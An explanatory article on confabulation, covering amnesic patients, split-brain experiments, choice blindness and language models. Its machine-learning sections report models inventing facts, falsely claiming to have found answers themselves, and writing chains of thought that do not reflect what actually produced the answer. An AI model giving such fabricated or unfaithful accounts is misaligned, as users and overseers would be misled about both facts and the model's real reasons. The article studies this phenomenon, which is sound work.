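# Confabulated explanations in people and in language models

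## What is a confabulated explanation?

Confabulation is a term from neurology for untrue stories that a patient tells in good faith. Researchers now also apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. HW, a 61-year-old patient with damage to both frontal lobes, told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. When the interviewer asked how he had got four children in four months, HW replied that they were adopted. Moscovitch reports in *Confabulation* (1995) that, according to HW's hospital record, he had been married for over 30 years. In a test of several language models, researchers planted wrong answers in the material they gave the models. For a question about The Hague, the planted answer was Douglas County. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted this and wrote that "there is indeed a The Hague, a village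 in Nebraska". *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) lists the village as fabricated geography.

Both accounts are fluent and wrong, and nothing suggests an attempt to mislead anyone. In the broad sense that covers both, confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that a system gives sincerely, or without intent to deceive, when it lacks access to the truth. The definition includes "or without intent to deceive" so that it applies to language models whether or not they can be sincere, which is an open question.

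*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a person who reports something she knows to be untrue or ill-grounded as deceiving, so lying is not confabulation. Honest error is closer to confabulation, but someone who repeats a wrong date from a misprinted textbook has a source, though a bad one, whereas HW had no usable memory of his wedding to consult. Hallucination in medicine means perceiving something that is not there, while in machine learning it has come to cover almost any false or unsupported output. According to *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on language models that shares its main title with Moscovitch's chapter, some writers prefer "confabulation" for models because it does not imply that they have sensory experiences. The paper concedes that the newer term is also an analogy from psychiatry, and that much of the technical literature uses the two interchangeably.

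The definition says "false or ungrounded" because a confabulation can happen to be true. Most of the published definitions that Bernecker (2017) collects in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* require falsehood. But a patient who has lost all access to his own biography may guess his age correctly. Bernecker also imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did in fact have it, undetected. Bortolotti therefore prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in the relevant evidence. Bernecker thinks this definition fails too, because some genuine memories are poorly justified and some confabulations are well justified. He proposes a causal test for memory, which is whether the person's seeming to remember an event depends, in the right way, on how he represented it in the past.

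### The clinical word

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in 1889, in patients with the memory disorder now named after him. The disorder comes from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking. Nobody is sure who coined the word "confabulation", but *Confabulations and related disorders* (Dalla Barba and Kopelman, 2016) suggests it was the German psychiatrists Wernicke and Bonhoeffer, in the early 1900s. Bonhoeffer distinguished two kinds, a dream-like one that arises unprompted and a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. The labels changed twice after that, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023), and in 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman settled on the pair in use today. Provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question that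 tests memory, while spontaneous confabulation occurs without such a question.

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a spontaneous confabulator, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed in the early 2000s. C believed that the year was 1976 and that he normally lived in the hospital. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had moved abroad, but his brother was visiting him every week. Kopelman adds that this florid kind of confabulation usually subsides within nine months to three years, though some provoked confabulation remains.

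A small study suggests that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are two disorders rather than one disorder in two strengths. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested 16 patients with severe amnesia. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had ever acted on their stories, for example by packing a suitcase for a trip to parliament. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words that patients produced when recalling a word list. One woman kept walking off to look after children who had long since grown up, yet she produced no false words. Another patient produced 37 but never confabulated in conversation.

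The same team tested the popular idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. They asked about people, places and things that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?"), so that every patient would have a gap. The confabulators were no more likely than anyone else to supply an answer. Moscovitch's account of HW allows for some gap-filling, but only at a second stage. HW's claim that he had been married for four months was a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a plain question. His claim that his children were adopted was a secondary one, which he produced to reconcile the first answer with having four grown children. Moscovitch blames a breakdown in the effortful part of remembering, in which a person searches for a memory and then checks whether it fits with everything else he knows.

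Clinicians still disagree about how broadly to use the word. Kopelman wants to keep it for false memories in neurological amnesia, and worries that a wider use would group together things with different causes. The psychologist Max Coltheart thinks healthy people confabulate too, because of a general "drive for causal understanding". Applying the term to healthy people's explanations, and even more so to models' explanations, means adopting Coltheart's broader use and accepting the risk that worries Kopelman.

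### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and selects one, usually with an element of chance. The program adds that token to the text and runs the step again. If *q* is the user's question and *x*₁ … *x*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

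P(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ | *q*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁).

Everything to the right of a bar is the model's input at that step. After the first token, this includes the model's own earlier output, which serves as input in the same way as the user's words.

The loop in which a language model generates text has no separate step that checks a sentence against the world before the model outputs it. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (2025), which proposes a rival design, points out that a convincing false answer may therefore be more probable than an admission of ignorance. Training can push the probabilities either way, but it has often rewarded guessing.

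The first tokens of an answer can strongly affect the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compared ordinary answers to trivia questions with answers given after a first-token cue, which supplies the opening token of the answer. Accuracy on the TriviaQA test rose in all 16 models, from 40.2% to 68.1% in a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 90.9% to 94.9% in one with 70 billion. Part of the gain must come from the hint itself, since a first token rules out many wrong answers. The benefit of a helpful start also doesn't show that a wrong start does harm. Such harm would be a case of commitment, the influence of a model's already written answer on everything it writes next.

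A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are trained to write such text, often at length. The text can help the model reach its answer, because once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result in producing every later token. The text also reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but that account may be untrue even when the answer is right.

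### What machine-learning papers mean by it

Some researchers borrowed the clinical vocabulary. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) reports that models tried to follow prompts that referred to a nonexistent section. The paper likens this to provoked confabulation, in which a clinician's question concerns a false memory.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in picking tokens. When asked several times what the protein STARD10 does, a model said once that it regulates the mTOR pathway, once that it is important for cell migration, and once that it regulates meiotic recombination. STARD10 actually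 transports lipids. The paper's detector samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. It then computes the entropy of the clusters, −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*. The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as their meanings vary more. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.79 at picking out wrong answers, against 0.69 for entropy computed over the wording alone. By design, it does not detect a common misconception that a model has learned and repeats every time.

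That sense is still in use, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) defines confabulation in nearly the opposite way, as an answer that stays wrong whatever one changes while running the model, because the knowledge is absent. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, use the word for fabricated facts about entities unknown to the model. An error that Farquhar and colleagues would count can fall outside the October definition, and vice versa, so comparing "confabulation rates" across papers requires first checking what the researchers counted.

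One 2026 paper, *The Character of Confabulation*, tries to measure Kopelman's own distinction in a reasoning model. It translates three clinical features into numbers:

- For confident delivery, it uses the entropy of the model's token probabilities.
- For elaborate storytelling, it uses an elaboration ratio.
- For failed self-monitoring, it uses the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual confidence.

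The researchers applied these to 200 answers to TriviaQA questions from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their automatic labels agreed well with 50 hand-labelled examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With reasoning switched off, the model refused to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66%. The paper labels the confabulation spontaneous on 29% of the questions and provoked on 37%.

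The shift from refusing to inventing is striking in a model that is tiny by current standards, but the clinical labels are harder to accept. All of these answers were replies to direct questions, so they were all provoked in Kopelman's sense. The measures detect whether an answer is confident and elaborate, and Schnider and colleagues had already objected that elaborateness is an arbitrary marker of spontaneous confabulation. One of their own spontaneous confabulators told stories that were neither grandiose nor elaborate.

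### Explaining oneself and explaining the world

A self-explanation is an account of why the speaker, human or model, chose, said or did something. An explanation of a fact is an account of why something in the world is so, and presupposes that the thing is so. C's remark about his brother is an explanation of a fact, even though the fact is about his own life, and one can test it by checking the visitors' book. Testing a self-explanation requires finding out what caused the behaviour, which is usually much harder.

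Writers easily conflate invented explanations of oneself with invented explanations of facts. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people invent reasons for their preferences. It suggests that models do something similar when they describe causal mechanisms they have no access to. That may well be right, but it needs separate evidence, because the 1977 finding is about how people explain themselves rather than how they explain facts.

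A single sentence can also fail in both ways. Llama's invented village is a false statement about Nebraska, and "I found" is a false statement about where the answer came from. The researchers found such false claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of Llama's answers that followed a planted error, or about 9% after a correction. The rate for six other models, all from 2024 or 2025, was 3.6% to 6.2%.

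Whether a claim is true is separate from whether it gives the speaker's real reason. Bortolotti imagines shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. Sylvia takes the pair on the right because it looks brightest to her, and says so. Roberto gives the same reason for taking that pair, but he chose it for its position, so only he is confabulating.

| | The reasons given are real | The reasons given are invented |
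|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Pipes burst in a hard frost because water expands as it freezes. | HW has four children, and says that he adopted them. |
| **The claim is false** | Sylvia calls her pair the brightest. No pair is, but her belief did decide her choice. | C says that his brother stays away because he has emigrated. The brother visits weekly. |

A true claim can have an invented explanation. HW does have four children, but confirming this doesn't support his adoption story. The lower left cell can contain only self-explanations, such as a correct account of why Sylvia believes something false. If a claim about the world is false, nothing makes it true, so every explanation of why it is true is wrong, however good the reasoning looks.

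The standard term for judging a model's self-explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation identifies what actually caused the answer. It resembles Bernecker's causal test, applied to answers instead of memories. Sylvia's explanation is faithful and Roberto's is not. Faithfulness is distinct from correctness, since a model can reach the right answer for one reason and report another. In the planted-answer test, one of Google's Gemini models concluded in its chain of thought that the document was wrong but gave the document's answer anyway, so its written reasoning did not produce that answer.

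Post-hoc rationalisation means composing reasons to fit a choice or answer that is already fixed. A model's answer may be fixed before the first word of its chain of thought appears. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer by altering their internal activity, a technique called steering, and then examined the reasoning that the models wrote. Some of it was confabulated, and some of it did not support the answer that followed. Reasons composed after an answer is fixed can still be true, so their timing alone does not show that they are confabulated. The steering experiment is informative because the researchers knew the real cause, having introduced it themselves, much as experimenters had done decades earlier with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected.

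## What did the split-brain experiments show about invented reasons?

Split-brain patients have had their corpus callosum cut to treat severe epilepsy. This is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. It has about 250 million fibres, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). Cutting it can stop a seizure from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. The cut also stops most of the information that one hemisphere receives from reaching the other, although smaller connections remain.

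Doctors missed this second effect at first. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that the neurologist Akelaitis examined the first series of patients in the 1940s and found very little wrong with them. In 1949 a neurophysiologist joked that the only demonstrable function of the corpus callosum was to spread seizures. Schechter thinks the surgeon had probably not cut all the way through, and Akelaitis had no way to test one hemisphere at a time.

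In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga describes work he did in the early 1960s as a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology. He tested a patient called W.J. before and after split-brain surgery. Before surgery, W.J. could name whatever appeared on either side of a screen. A month afterwards, he could no longer describe anything on the left side, but he could still respond to it correctly by pointing.

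When a person looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, both eyes send information from the left of the dot to the right hemisphere and information from the right of the dot to the left hemisphere. Covering one eye therefore would not limit a picture to one hemisphere. The experimenter flashes the picture on one side of the dot, typically for 100 to 250 milliseconds, so that the patient has no time to look towards it. The corpus callosum normally passes the information to the other hemisphere, but in a split-brain patient most of it stays on the side where it arrived.

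Most people need the left hemisphere to speak, so a split-brain patient can usually name only what appeared on the right. The right hemisphere sees what appears on the left and controls the fingers of the left hand, so a patient may say that he saw nothing while his left hand picks out the matching object.

### The chicken and the shovel

The best-known invented reason in this research came from P.S., a right-handed boy described in *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977). At about the age of two, he had convulsions that started on the left side of his brain. Seizures returned when he was ten, and surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but unusually he could use it to read and to spell out answers with Scrabble letters.

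The experimenters showed a different picture to each hemisphere of P.S.'s brain, then asked him to point to the cards that went with what he had seen.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| **Picture shown** | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| **Hand it controls** | Right | Left |
| **Card that the hand chose** | Chicken | Shovel |
| **Able to answer in speech?** | Yes | No |

An experimenter asked P.S. why he had chosen each card. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes his reply: "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken". He added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, rather than saying that he had no idea why his left hand had gone to the shovel.

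The experimenters could tell that the second half of this answer was wrong because they had supplied the cause themselves. P.S.'s left hand chose the shovel because it matched the snow scene, which the hemisphere he was speaking from had not received. His answer was therefore unfaithful as a self-explanation, even though a shovel can be used to clean a chicken shed.

A single trial can't rule out that P.S.'s answer was true. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), Gazzaniga notes that each hemisphere can move the upper muscles of both arms, and pointing at a card may need little more than those. P.S.'s left hemisphere could therefore have sent his left arm to the shovel because of the chicken shed, as he said. The left hand's choice matched the hidden picture, which is evidence against this, but with four cards, a blind choice would match it a quarter of the time. Gazzaniga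 writes that both hands picked the correct card easily, which suggests more than one such trial, but he gives no count.

Written commands come closer to closing the loophole, because the command causes the whole action. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) reports that P.S. stood up when the command "stand up" went to his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient who obeyed the same command and said he was thirsty and wanted to get a drink. The two papers may describe different occasions or give different versions of the same one.

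### The interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux used the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain such answers. According to Festinger, people feel stress when what happens doesn't match what they expect, and they try to reduce that stress. A patient who notices his body doing something he did not start would feel this stress, and finding a reason would relieve it.

Based on these experiments, Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains a process, the interpreter, that produces explanations of events, including the person's own behaviour. He thinks it operates in everyone and helps explain why people feel unified even though their brains consist of many specialised parts.

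Much of this goes beyond the observations. They show that a patient with no access to the cause of an action sometimes gives a plausible reason for it. Giving such a reason doesn't require a specialised process. A bystander who had seen the chicken claw and the two hands, but not the snow, might well have given P.S.'s answer. And if only the left hemisphere can speak, the observations cannot show that it is the only one that invents reasons.

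An experimenter could have tested this with P.S. by flashing a command to his left hemisphere, then asking his right hemisphere why he had obeyed and having it answer with Scrabble letters. The questions in the 1977 paper were about such things as his name, his mood and his favourite people, and none were about his reasons for doing something. Another patient, J.W., became able to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery, so he could have answered the same question aloud.

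Other evidence for a difference between the hemispheres does not depend on speech. In an experiment by George Wolford, which Gazzaniga describes in Scientific American, people guessed whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so anyone who always guessed "top" would be right 80% of the time. People usually look for a pattern instead. If they end up guessing "top" on 80% of trials, they will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, which is the score Gazzaniga reports. When split-brain patients used the right hemisphere, they kept choosing the top. When they used the left, they looked for a pattern and always had a theory about it when the experimenter asked.

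This supports Gazzaniga's claim that the left hemisphere is more inclined to look for order. But these people were looking for order in the lights, where there was none. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people explain facts when the task has a false premise built in, not about how they explain themselves.

The right hemisphere draws inferences too. When Gazzaniga's team flashed "fire" and then "arm" to a patient's right hemisphere, he drew a rifle with his left hand, so he had combined the two words into "firearm". Marinsek and Gazzaniga cite a 2005 experiment in which patients using the right hemisphere could judge whether one moving shape had caused another to move. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* proposes that the left hemisphere creates explanations to reduce uncertainty, while the right resolves inconsistencies.

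### How much the patients' answers can prove

The evidence from what patients said is thin. Gazzaniga says in the interview that he and his colleagues worked with these patients for 25 years before anyone asked them, "Why did you do that?" The dates in his 1998 article suggest it was about 16 years. Either way, the question came late, and the published examples come from a handful of people. LeDoux and colleagues write that P.S. "routinely took things in stride" and told a story that made sense of his actions. They do not say how many times the experimenters asked him for a reason or how often he said he didn't know, and a rate of confabulation would require both numbers.

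P.S. was also far from typical. Gazzaniga conceded in 1998 that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language, so the "stand up" test is impossible with most patients. In 1977 LeDoux and colleagues had warned that observations of P.S.'s right hemisphere showed what can exist "rather than what necessarily exists normally". Early seizures in his left hemisphere may have shifted some language to the right hemisphere, though nobody can be sure. Myers (1984) raises two worries about all split-brain research, that the samples are small and that long-term epilepsy may have changed the patients' brains.

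Some patients don't claim that they intended what their left hand did. One of the first, in 1940, said she would try to open a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left. She blamed poor muscle coordination on her left side. This was probably wrong, but she did not invent a purpose for the left hand. Marinsek and Gazzaniga say many more patients in the literature report not being in control of their left hands. So if there is pressure to supply a reason, patients don't always give in to it.

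A recent example is no better quantified. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a patient, TJ, to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built five of six patterns correctly and the sixth as a mirror image. The researchers find the episode compelling but call it anecdotal, and they stopped the right-hand test after TJ had attempted only two patterns.

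We also can't easily tell whether patients believed their own answers. "Why did you do that?" implies that the patient had a reason and knows it, so a cooperative person may simply guess. Gazzaniga describes another patient, N.G., guessing at colours in this way. When a green light appeared on her left, she might say "red", twitch slightly, and then try another colour. Other answers sound like jokes or retorts. L.B., whose right hemisphere had just given three pictures in a row a thumbs-down, remarked, "Guess I'm antisocial." A patient drew a smiling face after his right hemisphere was shown the word "smile". Asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?"

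A guess made without intent to deceive still counts as confabulation in the broad sense. But Gazzaniga's theory also requires the patient to believe his explanation, because it can hardly give him a feeling of unity otherwise. Schnider and colleagues tested belief in amnesic patients by checking whether they acted on what they said. It would help to know whether the patient who said he was thirsty then went for a drink. Researchers could also ask patients how confident they were in a reason, and make clear that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer.

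### One mind or two

All of these cases rely on the assumption that the patient, when speaking, had no access to what the right hemisphere had seen. *Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, challenged the textbook picture behind that assumption. It describes two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Neither could compare a picture on the left of the screen with one on the right, so their perception was divided. But both could report what was on either side, well above chance, with either hand or in speech. Pinto's team concluded that consciousness had stayed whole. If a patient could describe a picture shown only to his right hemisphere, an experimenter could not assume that he had explained his actions without knowing about it.

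Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other through small movements, as N.G.'s seem to have done with a twitch. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides, that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. They also suggested that patients in the early studies who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they saw something but could not identify or name it.

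The newer patients, who had their operations in Germany, fit the older picture better. Bekir and colleagues found disconnection in all three people they tested with complete sections. TJ located touches correctly in 26 of 26 trials when she answered with the hand that had been touched, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to answer with the other hand, where guessing would have given about 7 or 8. Michael Miller reported at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), that some of these patients had also done a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, a member of Pinto's team, argued the opposite at the same symposium, reporting that the way his two patients responded made no difference, even on trials where they were highly confident. The dispute is still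 open, and differences between patients may explain part of it.

A fourth German patient, BT, still had about one centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back after surgery, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to transfer visual information but not touch. But he passed every test, locating touches in 10 of 10 trials whether he answered with the same hand or the other. The researchers first tested him almost six years after surgery, so his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres. Earlier patients with a similar remnant, tested within months of surgery, had still shown some disconnection.

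BT's case makes it important to know exactly how much the surgeon cut. P.S.'s surgeons, who operated in 1976, could not confirm the extent of the cut with MRI scans, but LeDoux and colleagues had a behavioural check. On every Scrabble trial, P.S. could not name the words they flashed to his right hemisphere. Someone with BT's remaining fibres would probably have named them.

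## Do healthy people give reasons for choices they did not make?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people often explain their own behavior no better than split-brain patients do. Healthy people are an important comparison because split-brain patients are few and all of them had severe epilepsy, so their invented reasons might be peculiar to damaged brains.

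### The stockings

Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers, Sylvia and Roberto, have real predecessors in a sham consumer survey that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In it, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When he asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at him. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

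The experiment doesn't quite show that these shoppers chose by position and made up their reasons. A quarter of them would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no influence. Position may also have influenced them by making the last pair look better. In that case a shopper who praised its sheerness would, like Sylvia, be correctly reporting the mistaken belief that led to her choice.

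Another of their experiments has the same weakness. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% of people give the expected answer without any help, about half of those who gave it after the memory task would have given it anyway, and the reasons they gave may well have been correct. The experimenters could not tell which students the word pairs had influenced.

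### Subjects and outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence comes from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long job application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details:

- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive
- whether she had superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
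- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her.

Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Because readers saw different versions of the file, the researchers could calculate the actual average effect of each detail. They also asked observers who never saw the file to guess how such details would affect someone's opinion.

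The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For the first three qualities, the readers' explanations of their ratings had little relation to what had affected those ratings, but closely matched the guesses of observers who had read nothing. The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects.

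Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause such responses, not by introspection. They make these judgments using theories they share with everyone around them, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A correct self-explanation is therefore evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

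### Objections to the 1977 experiments

Nisbett and Wilson raised some of the objections themselves. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted they were bad at predicting which influences would work. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

A more serious problem is that the Bellows experiment compares averages. The averages would be the same if the readers had swapped reports, so they can't show whether any individual reader knew what had swayed her. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

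Agreement between readers and observers is also ambiguous, because they can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader might know from experience that the academic record impressed her, while an observer infers it from general knowledge. Efforts to tell these possibilities apart stalled during the 1980s, according to *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). The psychologist Peter White, who reviewed those efforts, called the original proposal "at present untestable".

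Philosophers still disagree about the stocking study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be able to introspect on her deciding without detecting what caused it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it concedes that people may miss the cause, so it doesn't show that the shoppers' answers were faithful.

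### The switched photographs

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided much of this problem. They let people choose freely and then secretly changed what they got, instead of secretly influencing the choice. The researchers therefore knew that each individual had not chosen the thing she was explaining.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Participants knew that he would sometimes ask for reasons, but not that he would secretly swap the photographs on three of the 15 trials. On those trials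 he had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. He slid the hidden card across while his sleeve covered the original, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

Participants objected at the time on 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Including switches they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and some had unlimited time. Those with unlimited time detected more switches, but no more than 27% even when the faces were dissimilar. The similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

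The researchers called this choice blindness, the failure to notice that what is presented as your choice is not what you chose. They also asked the participants who had reported nothing whether they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs, and 84% said yes.

Participants gave ordinary explanations, such as "I chose her because she smiled," about faces they had turned down. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. In one example from Johansson and colleagues, a participant claimed to have chosen a woman out of a love of blondes, but the face originally chosen had dark hair. A love of blondes can't have caused that choice, so this explanation is as clearly unfaithful as P.S.'s explanation of the shovel.

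### Do false reasons sound different?

In 2005, raters who did not know which trials were switched found no differences in how emotional, specific or certain people's reasons were for real and switched choices. The Lund team had expected huge differences, since reasons invented for a choice someone did not make might be vaguer or more hesitant. For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues repeated the face task with 80 new participants and analysed the transcripts by computer. After removing the switches that people detected (27.5%) and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. Half of the participants' answers were brief, averaging 20 words. For the rest, the experimenter nodded and prompted for up to a minute, which raised the average to 97 words.

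The team compared more than 30 features, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, word length, tense, and the use of "I", which other researchers had found to be less common in lies. Only two features differed, and only in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about switched ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% for real choices and 3.7% for switched ones. With so many comparisons, chance would probably produce one or two differences of this size. Neither difference appeared in the recordings from 2005. The same methods found more than 20 differences between men's and women's answers, so they were able to detect at least some differences.

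In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard concluded that people may justify their real choices by the same process that produces the false justifications. The Lund team replied that this was possible but untested. They said they would have preferred to find a difference between the two kinds of justification, because it would have helped them tell true reports from invented ones.

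Their caution was justified, because two accounts can sound alike even when only one is true. Word counts are also a weak way to tell them apart. Johansson and colleagues note that word-counting software identifies deliberate lies only 60 to 65% of the time, and that untrained people do no better than chance. Removing the detected switches may also have made the two sets of answers more alike, because the remaining trials were probably those in which people cared least which face they got. The comparison shows that fluency, detail and confidence are no evidence that a reason is real, but it doesn't show how many ordinary reasons are invented.

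### How often people notice

Moore and Haggard suspected that the choice between faces was too trivial. People rarely care which of two strangers is prettier, and they might defend a moral opinion more carefully. Later experiments have tested several kinds of choice.

The Lund team set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers compared two jams or smelled two teas and then sampled their favourite again. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and often missed them even with flavours as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

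To test moral opinions, the team gave people a questionnaire and asked them to rate their agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 9. Before participants discussed their answers, the team replaced two of the statements with their opposites and left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter then read the reversed position back to participants and asked them to confirm it. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals than others, and they missed nearly a third of them even when they had rated the original statement 1 or 9.

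Other researchers have found much higher rates. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) cites one experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

| Choice or opinion | Switches detected |
|---|---|
| Faces on cards | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
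| Very different jams or teas | At most a fifth at the time, under half in all |
| General moral principles | About a third at the time, plus 8% afterwards |
| Topical moral issues | Nearly half, almost all at the time |
| Political policies | About half |
| Familiar chocolate brands (children) | About 85% |
| One's own misconduct | Almost all |

The range is too wide for a single figure to describe how blind people are to their choices. Familiarity and personal importance seem to help people notice switches, but money may not. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants extra chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers if they chose well, and this had no measurable effect on how many switches they reported. This was a weak test, however, because motivation was already high without the raffle.

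### Noticing without saying so

Moore and Haggard also worried that participants might notice the switch and keep quiet. The Lund team thought this unlikely because many of the almost 500 people they had tested by 2006 were clearly astonished when they learned about the trick.

In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer screen. Eight times per participant, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds instead of the chosen one, and the participant then had to explain the choice. Participants reported 56% of these switches aloud at the time, so by the usual standard they were blind to the other 44%.

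After revealing the trick, the researchers gave participants a sheet with all 30 pairs and asked which ones the computer had switched. Participants identified 115 of the 138 switches they had not reported, or 83%, and wrongly picked about 3% of the unswitched pairs. Ten people had reported no switches during the experiment, yet on average they identified almost seven of their eight. Nine of these ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also grew larger on switched trials than on normal ones, even when participants reported nothing.

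This affects both the detection rate and how to interpret the reasons. Eight of the ten silent participants said that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Someone who knows that she chose the other picture but gives reasons for this one anyway is playing along rather than confabulating.

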